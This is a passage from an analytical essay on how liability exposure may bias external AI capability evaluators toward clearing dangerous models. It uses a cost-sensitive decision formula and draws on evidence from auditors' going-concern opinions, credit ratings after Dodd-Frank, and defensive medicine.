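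If the evaluator declares a crossing, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so declaring costs it (1 − p)F on average. Clearing costs it pM. Declaring is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so the evaluator declares when

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is its cut-off probability. Machine-learning researchers use the same formula for programs when some mistakes are worse than others. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate, because the bank would lose much more by paying out on a fraud than by annoying a customer.

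Elkan also points out that multiplying every cost by the same number changes no decision. A reform that halved both of an evaluator's exposures would therefore leave its cut-off unchanged, though the smaller sums might give its other motives more influence.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer would sue over one in ten false alarms, and victims would sue over one in a hundred missed crossings. Either suit would cost the evaluator $5 million, which is everything it has, including insurance.

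- F = 10% × $5 million = $0.5 million
- M = 1% × $5 million = $0.05 million
- Cut-off = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 91%

This evaluator would clear an AI model that it thought 90% likely to have crossed.

Now suppose society counts a missed crossing as 20 times worse than a false alarm. Putting 1 and 20 into the formula gives 1/21, a cut-off of 4.8%. Airport security also acts on low probabilities because, as Ling and Sheng (2008) note in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, missing a passenger with a bomb is far worse than searching an innocent one.

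People will disagree about the weight of 20, but the direction of the gap hardly depends on it. The evaluator in the example acts as if a false alarm were ten times worse than a missed crossing, which few people outside the developer would accept.

The result is much more sensitive to the 1% chance that victims sue over a missed crossing. If they would sue over one missed crossing in ten, the cut-off falls to 50%, and if they would sue over half of them, it falls to 17%. The 10% chance that the developer sues over a false alarm is just as uncertain, because most of its claims are weak. If it sued over only one false alarm in fifty, the cut-off would be 67%.

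### From the cut-off to the number of errors

The number of mistakes a cut-off causes depends on how good the tests are and how common crossings are. Suppose the evaluator sums up its evidence in a single score. AI models that haven't crossed the threshold score 0 on average, those that have crossed score 2 on average, and each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* uses the same spacing to illustrate the theory of such decisions, but the spacing is chosen for convenience and is not an estimate for AI tests. Suppose also that 20% of the AI models that reach the evaluator have crossed.

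The calculation is easiest in odds. Before testing, the odds of a crossing are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A score of s multiplies these odds by e^(2s − 2), which is the ratio of the two bell curves' heights at that score.

A 91% cut-off means odds of 10, so the evidence has to multiply the starting odds of 0.25 by 10 / 0.25 = 40. Solving 2s − 2 = ln 40 gives a score of s = 2.84. That is 0.84 standard deviations above the average for AI models that have crossed the threshold, so 80% of those models score lower. Only 0.2% of models that have not crossed it score higher.

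Society's cut-off of 4.8% corresponds to odds of 1 to 20, or 0.05. Since the prior odds are 0.25, the evaluator should declare a crossing when the evidence multiplies them by at least 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. Solving 2s − 2 = ln 0.2 gives a cut-off score of s = 0.20. With this cut-off, the evaluator misses only 4% of the AI models that have crossed the threshold but wrongly declares a crossing for 42% of those that haven't.

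The table applies these rates to 1,000 evaluations. The last column counts each false alarm as 1 and each missed crossing as 20.

| Cut-off | Missed crossings, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 800 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% (the invented evaluator) | 160 | 2 | about 3,200 |
| 50% (both errors count equally) | 76 | 36 | about 1,550 |
| 4.8% (society's weights) | 7 | 338 | about 480 |

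Declaring a crossing in all 1,000 cases without running any tests would cause 800 false alarms and no missed crossings. On society's weights, that is a quarter of the harm the evaluator causes, so its testing would be worse than useless, as it would be for any weight on missed crossings above about five.

The bottom row is also worrying, because nearly two in three of its declarations would be wrong, and developers would have good reason to complain about such an evaluator. Society's cut-off makes the best use of poor evidence, but better evidence would help everyone. If the two averages were four standard deviations apart instead of two, the 91% cut-off would miss 14% of crossings instead of 80%, and society's cut-off would raise false alarms on about 6% of AI models that hadn't crossed the threshold instead of 42%. Fear of lawsuits therefore matters less in clear cases like Astra's.

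### Why a bigger disaster doesn't raise M

The evaluator can't lose more than it owns, which limits M even for a disaster that kills thousands of people. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a standard work on defendants who can't pay, builds this limit into a formal model of accidents.

The hypothetical evaluator has $5 million, so M is 1% of $5 million whether the disaster does $5 million of damage or $50 billion. If it could pay for a $1 billion disaster, M would be 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, and its cut-off would be 0.5 / 10.5, or 4.8%. This matches society's cut-off only by coincidence, but it shows how much of the problem comes from how little the evaluator can pay.

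The cap also applies to F. If a developer lost $100 million to a delay and could collect all of it, F would rise to $10 million, and with M also at $10 million the cut-off would be 50%. When both losses are far more than the evaluator owns, the cut-off depends only on the chances of a suit, and chances of 10% and 1% again put it at 91%.

Shavell adds a qualification that partly favours liability. If the law makes people pay for every accident they cause, those with few assets take too little care. If it makes them pay only for accidents caused by carelessness, they may take full care even when their assets are smaller than the possible loss, because careful people escape liability completely. Injured people would usually have to prove that an evaluator was careless, so even a small evaluator has some reason to test properly. It is less clear whether it also has a reason to lower its cut-off,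 because an evaluator that runs every recommended test and then clears the AI model can say that it did its job.

That defence would fail if the evaluator had written down an 80% probability of a crossing and cleared the AI model anyway, because the victims' lawyers would get the document in discovery and could use it as very strong evidence of negligence. The 91% cut-off is therefore realistic only for an evaluator that never records its probability or that talks itself into a lower one. Requiring evaluators to state their probabilities would probably do some good for this reason alone.

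### When a correct declaration costs money too

So far the evaluator has paid nothing for being right. But a developer may sincerely believe that a correct finding is wrong, or may sue for breach of confidentiality instead. It may also simply end the contract. Let C be the evaluator's expected cost from a correct declaration. Declaring now costs (1 − p)F + pC, clearing still costs pM, and the same algebra gives a cut-off of

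F / (F + M − C)

With C at $0.04 million, the cut-off is 0.5 / 0.51, or 98%. Under the same assumptions about test scores, the evaluator would miss 95% of crossings.

Once C reaches M, the cut-off is 100% and the evaluator never declares a crossing, however strong its evidence. Elkan describes the general case. A wrong label should cost more than a right one, and if missing a positive case costs no more than correctly identifying it, labeling every case negative minimizes cost.

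An evaluator can easily reach that point because M is so small. In the example, M is a 1% chance of losing $5 million, so C equals M if the developer would sue over one correct declaration in a hundred. If the developer sued over correct declarations as readily as over false alarms, C would be ten times M.

Protection for evaluators has to start before anyone settles who was right. When a developer sues, nobody may yet know whether the AI model has crossed the threshold. If a clause protected only findings later proved correct, the evaluator would still have to pay lawyers to prove the finding, and C would stay high.

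### The inconclusive report

Besides declaring a threshold crossed or clearing the model, an evaluator can report that the evidence is inconclusive, or qualify its conclusion so heavily that readers can't hold it to one. METR partly did this in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol by giving a verdict while disavowing its own headline measurements.

Researchers who design classifiers call this option "rejection". *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the basic rule, which dates from 1970. If the penalty for declining to answer is a fraction c of the penalty for a mistake, the program should decline whenever the probability of a positive case is between c and 1 − c. For example, if c is 0.2, it should decline when that probability is between 20% and 80%.

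That rule treats both mistakes as equally costly. For an evaluator whose mistakes cost F and M, let K be the cost of an inconclusive report, for instance from a client who wanted an answer and refuses to pay. An inconclusive report is cheaper than clearing when K < pM, and cheaper than declaring when K < (1 − p)F. Leaving C aside, it is the cheapest choice when

K/M < p < 1 − K/F

If K is $10,000, another invented figure, the lower limit is 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.01 / 0.5, or 98%. The evaluator clears the AI model below 20%, declares a crossing above 98%, and reports that it can't tell in between. That third option stops being worthwhile only when K exceeds about $45,000, where the two limits meet.

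Of the 200 AI models in the earlier example that have crossed the threshold, the evaluator would now clear 32, declare 10 crossed, and report 158 as inconclusive. It would also report 127 of the other 800 as inconclusive, so more than half of its inconclusive reports would concern models that had crossed. A reader who understood the evaluator's incentives should treat an inconclusive report as a warning.

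The effect of allowing inconclusive reports depends on what the developer may do after receiving one. If developers may release the AI model, 190 of the 200 dangerous models are released without extra safeguards, compared with 160 when the evaluator had to choose. If the law instead requires safeguards until someone resolves the doubt, that number falls to 32, but 127 models are delayed unnecessarily. Total harm on society's weights is then about 770, compared with 3,200 when the evaluator had to choose. However, an inconclusive report would then hurt the developer nearly as much as a declaration does, so the developer would have more reason to sue over it, and K would rise.

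C also matters more once the evaluator can file an inconclusive report. Even if the evaluator is certain of a crossing, declaring it costs C, while an inconclusive report costs only K. The evaluator will therefore stop declaring crossings altogether once C exceeds K, even if C is still below M. If K is $10,000, any chance above 0.2% of a $5 million suit is enough.

### When the evaluator can't predict the court

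The calculation treats the chance of a suit as fixed, but an evaluator can lower it by testing longer or gathering more evidence. The evaluator can't know in advance how much testing or evidence a court will consider enough. Calfee and Craswell (1985) analysed this kind of uncertainty in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper. One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to farmers' fields.

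The railway chooses a level of risk, x, without knowing where the court will draw the line. It expects to gain B(x) − q(x)L(x), where B is its benefit from running more trains or spending less on spark arresters, L is the expected damage to the fields, and q is the chance that a court holds it liable. Cutting the risk reduces the damage, but the railway saves money from that only if a court would have made it pay, so this incentive is too weak. Cutting the risk also lowers the chance of paying anything at all, and this second incentive can make the railway too careful. Write x* for the level of risk that is best for society, and a prime (′) for how fast a quantity rises with x. The railway will be too careful if

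q′(x*)L(x*) > [1 − q(x*)]L′(x*)

Calfee and Craswell show that these two incentives need not cancel out, even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Other things equal, excessive care is more likely when damages are large. So a legislator can't assume that random mistakes by courts will leave evaluators unaffected.

An evaluator faces more legal exposure from declaring a crossing than from clearing an AI model, so it will probably want more evidence before declaring. That might be harmless with unlimited time, but SecureBio had four days with Astra, and an evaluator that runs out of time before it has enough evidence will not declare a crossing.

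The excessive care comes from a jump in what the defendant pays. A railway that falls just short of the standard must pay for the whole fire, including damage that a careful railway would also have caused. Calfee and Craswell find that if it paid only for the extra damage caused by falling short, the incentive to be too careful would disappear, leaving only the weaker incentive to be careless. An evaluator whose tests fell slightly short would face the same jump if a court charged it for the developer's entire delay.

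The cut-off formula still holds, because Calfee and Craswell's results apply to choices along a continuous scale, such as how much to test, while the formula applies to a choice between two verdicts. They accept that where a person has only two options, the older rule of setting the penalty at the harm divided by the chance of punishment still works. For a missed crossing that does $1 billion of harm and has a 1% chance of leading to a suit, the penalty would have to be $100 billion. An evaluator with $5 million can't pay that, so higher damages for missed crossings can't fix a small evaluator's cut-off. Lowering F and C is the more practical way to change its exposure.

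Later work is more cautious about the effects of legal uncertainty. *Probabilistic Compliance* calls the relationship between uncertainty and deterrence ambiguous and largely undeveloped in theory, but finds that people tend to comply more when there is less uncertainty. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* finds that uncertainty makes people worse off when bigger departures from the law bring a greater chance of enforcement or heavier sanctions. Evaluators are probably in that position, since a developer is more likely to sue over a poorly supported declaration. They would have good reason to want a statute that specifies how much testing is enough.

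Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion makes defendants even more careful when they must pay for the whole loss. In the worked example, it would not affect the choice between declaring and clearing, because the evaluator would lose the same $5 million in either suit. But it would make the inconclusive report more attractive, because a risk-averse evaluator would prefer a small certain cost to a small chance of ruin.

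### Motives other than lawsuits

Conscience is the most obvious omission, and it lowers the cut-off. Many people who work for evaluators do so because they want to prevent catastrophes. The invented evaluator's cut-off would fall from 91% to 50% if its staff minded a missed crossing as much as losing another $450,000, and to 4.8% if they minded it as much as losing another $10 million or so. Neither figure seems impossible for people who think thousands of lives are at stake. A sense of mission can also raise the cut-off, though, if the staff believe they can only do good by keeping the developer's cooperation.

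Concern for reputation can move the cut-off in either direction. An evaluator that cleared an AI model shortly before a disaster might never get work again, which lowers the cut-off. But a developer will dispute a false alarm immediately and in public, while many missed crossings will never come to light, which raises it. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models officials who care about the public but also want to avoid criticism. They end up making decisions that keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes hidden. For an evaluator, that would usually mean clearing the AI model, since the developer is most likely to complain.

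The American state commissions that regulate electricity prices provide some evidence for this. The published version of *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* reports that commissions with longer terms of office held more rate reviews and that households in their states had lower bills. Presumably commissioners with secure jobs worried less about complaints from the power companies. The finding is only a correlation, and commissioners, unlike evaluators, are public officials with fixed terms. But it suggests that someone can lean towards the party that complains loudest without any threat of a lawsuit.

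People also don't respond to costs as precisely as the formula assumes. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) reviews laboratory studies in which people judged unclear signals for different rewards and penalties, and did not easily adjust their cut-offs to match. An evaluator may therefore move only part of the way from its honest judgment towards 91%, particularly if nobody on its staff has worked out F and M.

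Criminal penalties can deter people who have too little money to be deterred by damages. Shavell suggests them as one remedy for this problem, but warns that punishments such as prison are costly for society. The threat of prosecution for a knowingly false all-clear would lower the cut-off in blatant cases. It would lower it much less in close cases, because a prosecutor could rarely prove that the evaluator didn't believe its own report.

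## Testing the prediction on auditors and credit rating agencies

There is no record of a developer suing an AI evaluator over a finding, so evidence on whether such suits would change findings has to come from other professions. Company auditors are a close parallel. An auditor who seriously doubts that a client will survive the coming year must add a warning, known as a going-concern opinion, to the audit report. The client pays for the audit and has good reason to dislike the warning, because it can scare away investors and lenders. A year later, anyone can check whether the company went bankrupt.

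Most of the legal danger, though, comes from investors who lose money in a collapse and sue the auditor for failing to warn them. So if professionals tend to avoid whichever error brings lawsuits, auditors should warn too often where investors can sue easily, and less often once suing becomes harder.

### The auditor's cut-off

American securities law requires auditors to assess whether there is "substantial doubt" that a company can stay in business through the next fiscal year. *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives*, a working paper on how judges' politics affect auditors, notes that the auditing rules did not define the phrase. Auditors therefore had to decide how much doubt was substantial.

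An auditor can issue a false warning about a company that survives, or miss a failure by giving no warning before a bankruptcy. Deloitte missed the failure of the retailer Sears by issuing a standard opinion before the company filed for bankruptcy, even though Sears' own managers had disclosed substantial doubt about its future, according to Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors*.

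The working paper's formula for an auditor's cut-off probability has the same form as the one for an AI evaluator, F / (F + M). Here F is the cost of a false warning, which could include lost business and a suit by the client. M is the chance λ that investors sue over a missed failure, multiplied by the amount W that the auditor would lose. The cut-off is therefore

F / (F + λW)

Suppose that a false warning costs the auditor $1 million and a suit over a missed failure costs $20 million (both figures are invented). If investors sue over 5% of missed failures, the cut-off is 50%. If they sue over 10%, it falls to 33%, and at 15% it falls to 25%. Each further increase in risk lowers the cut-off by less, so an auditor who already expects a suit after every missed failure has little room to lower it further. The formula also implies that a large firm, which has more to lose, should warn more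 readily than a small one.

### After Congress made suits harder

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for investors to bring class actions against auditors. It also limited an auditor who had failed to warn of a bankruptcy to a proportionate share of the damages. But the same Act wrote the duty to assess a company's survival into federal law. The reduced liability should have led auditors to issue fewer warnings, while the statutory duty, if it had any effect, should have led them to issue more.

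Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, found that auditors were less likely to have warned of a company's failure after the 1995 Act. The study examined the last audit reports of 383 listed companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. Since all the companies failed, every report without a warning was a missed failure. The researchers controlled for each company's size and financial stress, whether it had defaulted, and the delays before the audit report and the bankruptcy filing. Auditors issued fewer warnings to companies under little financial stress, which the researchers attributed to auditors' greater leeway in those cases. That fits the premise that lawsuits can sway a finding only where the evidence leaves room for judgment.

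In *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments*, Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2006) repeated the test on 694 financially stressed companies that entered bankruptcy between 1991 and 2001. They found the same decline, which was largest among the Big 6, the six biggest accounting firms of the time. A plausible reason is that the Act helped those firms most, because investors could previously pursue them for damages that other defendants couldn't pay.

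These two studies share two authors and cover mostly the same years, so they count as less than two independent tests. They also compare auditors before and after 1995, and auditors may have become more optimistic simply because the late 1990s were a boom. Still, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, said in 2000 that the reduced threat of lawsuits could influence auditors, according to Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) in *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment*.

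Changes in state law give a cleaner comparison because they affected some auditors and not others. California sharply restricted outsiders' claims against auditors with the Bily ruling in 1992, and New Jersey did so in 1995. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, compared the change in warnings to distressed companies in those states with the change elsewhere over the same period. Warnings fell significantly in California and New Jersey relative to the other states. A national boom can't explain this because it would have affected the other states too.

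Two states is a small sample, and a fall in warnings isn't necessarily bad, since some of the missing warnings may have been false. Still, this is probably the best evidence that liability itself changes what professionals report.

### Where suits are more likely

The working paper on judges studies the same question by comparing places where lawsuits are more and less dangerous. The American federal appeals courts have 12 regional circuits, and three randomly chosen judges decide each appeal. The paper measures a circuit's ideology by the chance that such a panel would have a majority of Democratic appointees. Earlier research had found that investors in the more liberal circuits sued more often, lost fewer cases to early dismissal and won larger settlements.

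Smaller audit firms gave distressed companies significantly more warnings in liberal circuits than in conservative ones. The Big 4, the largest firms, gave about the same number in both. In conservative circuits, where lawsuits were less of a threat, the Big 4 warned more readily than the smaller firms. The paper's explanation is that investors sue rich firms even in conservative circuits, so judges being more liberal adds little to the risk those firms already face.

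The additional warnings from smaller firms came with significantly more false warnings. The rate of missed bankruptcies did not differ significantly between large and small firms, whatever the judges' politics, so there is no sign that the extra warnings helped smaller firms catch more bankruptcies. But bankruptcies are rare, so such an improvement would be hard to detect.

Smaller audit firms respond to more than lawsuits. The working paper cites research by DeFond, Francis and Hallman, who found that smaller firms' warnings depended on how close the firm was to a regional SEC office, while the Big 4's did not. Most AI evaluators are more like the small audit firms than the Big 4, because they have little money for a plaintiff to win. The small firms are also the ones that appear to have favoured their clients when a lawsuit was unlikely.

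All of this assumes that a warning protects the auditor. That is hard to show, because auditors of troubled companies both issue more warnings and get sued more often. A simple comparison might find that auditors who warn are sued more, even if each warning lowered the risk. Kaplan and Williams (2013), in *Do going concern audit reports protect auditors from litigation?*, addressed this by estimating two equations together, one for the effect of lawsuit risk on warnings and the other for the effect of warnings on lawsuits. They found that auditors warned more when the risk of a suit was higher, and that warning made a suit less likely.

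Kaplan and Williams started with 1,211 listed companies involved in securities class actions between 1986 and 2009, and narrowed these to 147 under financial stress, according to W. P. Carey Magazine's *Breaking bad news may deter suits* (2013). They found outcomes for 127 of the lawsuits. An earlier warning made the auditor less likely to pay a large settlement, which they defined as more than $2 million. It was less clear whether a warning made dismissal or a small settlement more likely. The sample is small, and estimates of this kind depend on the researchers finding a factor that affects warnings without directly affecting lawsuits, or the reverse.

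A warning protects auditors legally because an investor who bought shares after reading it will struggle to claim that the auditor misled them. A declaration that an AI model had crossed a capability threshold would protect the evaluator from lawsuits by the model's victims in much the same way, but not from lawsuits by the developer.

### How often the warnings are wrong

Auditors often make both errors. *There's No Place Like Home*, a study of how an auditor's home state influences warnings, reports that earlier research has repeatedly found warnings before only about half of bankruptcies. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* followed 2,921 companies that received a first warning between 1999 and 2015 and found that 16.8% entered bankruptcy within a year. By that measure, about five in six warnings were false.

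These figures give a rough idea of how auditors weigh the two errors. If the auditors' estimates were accurate and the companies they warned about had a 16.8% chance of bankruptcy on average, their cut-off was at most 16.8%. Setting F / (F + M) equal to 16.8% makes M about five times F, so auditors acted as if a missed failure cost at least about five times as much as a false warning.

Fear of investors' lawsuits may explain only part of that ratio. "Substantial doubt" could reasonably mean a one-in-six chance of failure, in which case the auditors were following the rules. Some companies probably survived because the warning made managers cut costs or find a buyer. One year of bankruptcy records also leaves out companies that failed in other ways or failed later.

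An error count can also hide the most serious errors. *Going Concern Modifications, CPA Firm Size, and the Enron Effect* (2008) examined 1,204 listed companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1997 and 2005, a period that included the collapse of the energy company Enron and then of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The 18 largest bankruptcies accounted for 47% of all the assets involved. Auditors could have warned about every other bankruptcy in the sample and still failed to warn about companies holding nearly half the assets. An AI evaluator's record could be misleading in the same way if the one threshold crossing it missed involved a model that caused a disaster.

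Public criticism can increase warnings without new liability. *The Global Financial Crisis*, which covers bankruptcies from 2004 to 2010, found that auditors were significantly more likely to warn of a coming bankruptcy once the crisis had begun, even though regulators and the business press complained that auditors had failed to warn of many bankruptcies during the crisis. Auditors may have been protecting their reputations, or the danger may have become easier to see. Either explanation makes it harder to attribute every change in the number of warnings to lawsuits.

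### Clients who dismiss the auditor

A client that dislikes a warning can hire another auditor. Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, studied dismissals after Big 6 firms issued new warnings between 1988 and 1999. Audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's audit, were better at protecting the auditor from dismissal when they had more independent members, more governance experience and smaller shareholdings.

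The later paper *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality* found no significant link between a committee's accounting expertise and dismissals after a warning, and contrasted this with earlier research. Both findings can be true, because a director who understands accounting isn't necessarily independent of the managers.

Companies can also look for an auditor who will not warn in the first place, which researchers call opinion shopping. It is hard to detect because a company that changes auditors often gets another bad opinion. To address this, Clive Lennox estimated, in a study of British companies published in 2000, the opinion each company would have received had it made the opposite choice about whether to keep its auditor. He concluded that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often, so the shopping had worked. On this account, a company can shop successfully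 by keeping a lenient auditor as well as by dismissing a strict one.

Auditors therefore face opposing pressures from clients, who punish warnings, and investors, who punish missed failures. The threat from investors is large. Legal costs can reach hundreds of millions of dollars and are audit firms' second-largest expense, according to W. P. Carey Magazine. This helps explain why the Reform Act had an effect, since it weakened the threat from investors without changing the one from clients.

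### Credit ratings after Dodd-Frank

For credit rating agencies, Congress increased liability instead of reducing it. The agencies had given high grades to mortgage securities that defaulted in 2007 and 2008, and when investors sued, the agencies usually argued that a rating is an opinion. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made that defence easier to overcome. An investor suing for securities fraud now had to show only that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to punish agencies, and let it suspend an agency's registration for a class of securities if the agency's ratings were inaccurate.

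Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, argue that these penalties are one-sided. An agency that gives a high rating to a company that then defaults can expect trouble from investors or the SEC, but neither is likely to object to a low rating for a company that stays solvent. The rated company might object, as Compuware did, but it would probably lose. The researchers therefore tested whether the Act made agencies more careful and their ratings more accurate, or led them to lower their ratings to protect themselves.

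They collected 26,625 rating announcements on American corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012, excluding banks and other financial companies. They counted a rating as a false warning if it was below investment grade ("junk") and the bond did not default within a year. They also measured how much prices fell after a downgrade, because investors should react less if they think the agency issued the downgrade to protect itself.

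| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | BB+ (junk) | BBB− (investment grade) |
| False warnings, as a share of ratings | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | 1.023% | 0.654% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | 2.461% | 1.248% |

Once Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for companies' finances, the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before, and the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high, which raised the probability of a false warning by about 14 percentage points. The top two rows, where ratings got better and false warnings became rarer, seem to contradict the theory because they don't account for companies' recovery from the recession, which brought higher profits and less debt. Upgrades moved prices about as much as before the Act.

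None of the bonds in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, so by the study's own measure, stricter ratings had no missed failures to prevent and could only produce more false warnings. The rarity of defaults also limits what we can infer from the figure of 1.84. Almost every junk rating counts as a false warning, so the increase in false warnings partly repeats the finding that ratings fell. The researchers got similar results when they waited two years for a default and when they counted only the weaker junk ratings. The smaller reaction to downgrades is more independent evidence, although for share prices the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

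The effects were concentrated in industries where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced the least competition from Fitch, the third big agency. The odds of a false warning rose about eightfold there, compared with 1.35-fold elsewhere. Dimitrov and colleagues take this as a sign that the agencies were protecting their reputations, since a reputation is worth more to a firm with few competitors. Lawsuits could have caused the effects by threatening those reputations, but so could the SEC's new powers, and the study can't separate the two.

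Another part of the Act made agencies liable as experts for ratings quoted in the official documents for a new security, so the agencies refused to let their ratings be quoted there. Because asset-backed securities needed those ratings, the market for them froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for that market. Brundage and colleagues' prediction that AI auditors may decline the riskiest work is therefore at least as plausible as the prediction that they will take it and bias their findings. If a law required an outside finding before a developer could release a model, and evaluators generally refused to provide one, releases would stop and the government would face pressure to drop the requirement.

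### Other explanations for the change in ratings

The recession is the obvious alternative explanation to Dodd-Frank, but adding measures of the economy and the stock market didn't change the main results. Dimitrov and colleagues also ran the same tests on the 2001 recession and found that ratings became stricter then too, with more false warnings. That is a problem for the simplest version of their argument, because no comparable liability law explains the earlier change. But in 2001, unlike after Dodd-Frank, ratings did not tighten more in industries where the agencies had more reputation to protect, and investors did not react less to downgrades. Around Dodd-Frank, the extra strictness in those industries also grew as the bill came closer to passing, which supports the Act as the cause.

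The smaller reaction to downgrades has another possible cause. Until October 2010, an exemption from the SEC's fair-disclosure rule let companies tell rating agencies bad news that they hadn't told the public. Dodd-Frank ended the exemption. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) reports that companies then shared less bad news with the agencies and that downgrades became less timely. Investors may therefore have reacted less because agencies knew less, rather than because agencies were defending themselves. Researchers studying AI evaluators after a change in liability law will have the same difficulty separating the two causes if the evaluators' access to models changes at the same time.

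Later studies disagree about the effect on ratings. *The impact of the Dodd Frank act on the informational content* supports Dimitrov and colleagues, finding that Fitch's ratings had less effect on borrowing costs after the Act. In *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2022) report that ratings became more informative, and that the effect depended on the complexity of the rated asset. Different assets may require different amounts of judgment, so an average across all bonds could hide gains in some and losses in others.

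The ratings of American state governments fit the prediction least well. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that Standard & Poor's gave states higher and more stable ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act, with fewer downgrades and more upgrades. If the Act had made the agency afraid of being too generous, those ratings should have fallen. A state government is very unlikely to default, so the agency may have seen little danger in a high rating. Or the theory may hold for corporate bonds and not for much else.

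Some evidence suggests that pressure can improve accuracy. Dimitrov and colleagues cite Cheng and Neamtiu, who found that ratings became more timely and accurate after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 in response to Enron and other frauds. The effect of a new penalty probably depends on whether investigating further or giving a lower rating is the cheaper way for the agency to reduce its risk.

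Excessive caution also does harm. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) compared low-rated companies with similar unrated ones. After the Act, the low-rated companies borrowed and invested significantly less, apparently to avoid another downgrade. If evaluators declared too many crossings, developers could similarly hold back models that were safe to release.

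### What carries over to AI evaluators

Of these findings, the direction of the effect transfers best to AI evaluators. Professionals report less of whatever exposes them to lawsuits, at least when the decision calls for judgment. Auditors mostly fear suits from investors, so greater exposure makes them warn more. An evaluator who mostly feared a suit from the developer would probably declare fewer crossings. The size of the effect doesn't transfer, because audit firms have faced investors' suits for decades, while AI evaluators have no such history to judge the risk by.

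The evidence may understate the problem for AI evaluators. An auditor who wants to please a client has to worry about being sued by investors, but for an evaluator, the developer may be both the most likely plaintiff and the source of future work. Unless victims can sue, avoiding a lawsuit and winning more work both favour clearing the model.

Legislators should be careful about giving evaluators general immunity. The Reform Act protected auditors from lawsuits over missed failures, and auditors then missed more of them, even though the Act also wrote the duty to look for problems into federal law. A statute that protected AI evaluators from lawsuits by victims as well as developers would remove M along with F, but evaluators would still have a commercial interest in clearing models.

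Researchers could measure all this in auditing because bankruptcy is public and usually has a date. An AI evaluator's missed crossing may never come to light, for example if nobody uses the dangerous ability. A correct declaration can also look like a false alarm, because the developer adds safeguards and the disaster doesn't happen. Without outcomes to count, an evaluator could lean towards clearing models for years before anyone noticed. The most practical substitute for outcomes is probably to have a second team re-test a sample of cleared models, with more time and no knowledge of the first verdict.

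## Testing the prediction on doctors

Doctors, like auditors, often have to act on uncertain evidence, and patients can sue them if they get it wrong. Researchers use the term "defensive medicine" for departures from sound care meant to lower the risk of a lawsuit. Relias Media's *Defensive medicine comes at a high cost to doctors* gives the usual names for its two forms. "Assurance behavior" means ordering extra tests or treatment of little or no medical value to prevent a bad outcome, discourage a claim, or persuade a court that the care was good enough. "Avoidance behavior" means staying away from legal risk, for instance by turning down patients with complicated illnesses or giving up dangerous operations.

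An unneeded scan rarely leads to a lawsuit because it rarely injures anyone, and an insurer or the taxpayer often pays most of the bill. A missed tumour can kill the patient, leaving the family with medical records as evidence and a loss large enough for a lawyer to take the case. Few injured patients sue, but a missed tumour is still the greater legal risk for the doctor. Suppose an unneeded scan costs the doctor $50 in complaints and lost time, and a missed tumour costs $5,000 in legal exposure (both figures are invented). By the formula F / (F + M), the doctor should order a scan whenever the chance of a tumour exceeds 50 / 5,050, or about 1%.

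So we would again expect doctors to err towards raising the alarm. Too much caution costs everyone who pays premiums or taxes a little, while too little harms one patient who knows which doctor to blame. For an AI evaluator, a false alarm harms one developer who knows which evaluator to blame, while the harm from a missed danger is spread over many people, so we would expect the opposite bias.

A scan is also a way to gather evidence, whereas declaring a threshold crossed is a conclusion. A worried doctor can find out more before deciding, but an evaluator with four days to test a model often can't.

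### What doctors say they do

In May 2003 David Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many claims, including obstetrics and neurosurgery. The insurance market was volatile at the time, and the researchers wanted to know whether uncertainty about cover made doctors more defensive, according to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*. Nine in ten of the 824 doctors said they practised defensive medicine, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005) reported.

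That figure is a poor measure of how much care changes, because a doctor who orders one pointless scan a year counts the same as one who orders one every day. Many doctors also wanted legislators to restrict malpractice suits, which gave them a reason to say that suits were distorting their work.

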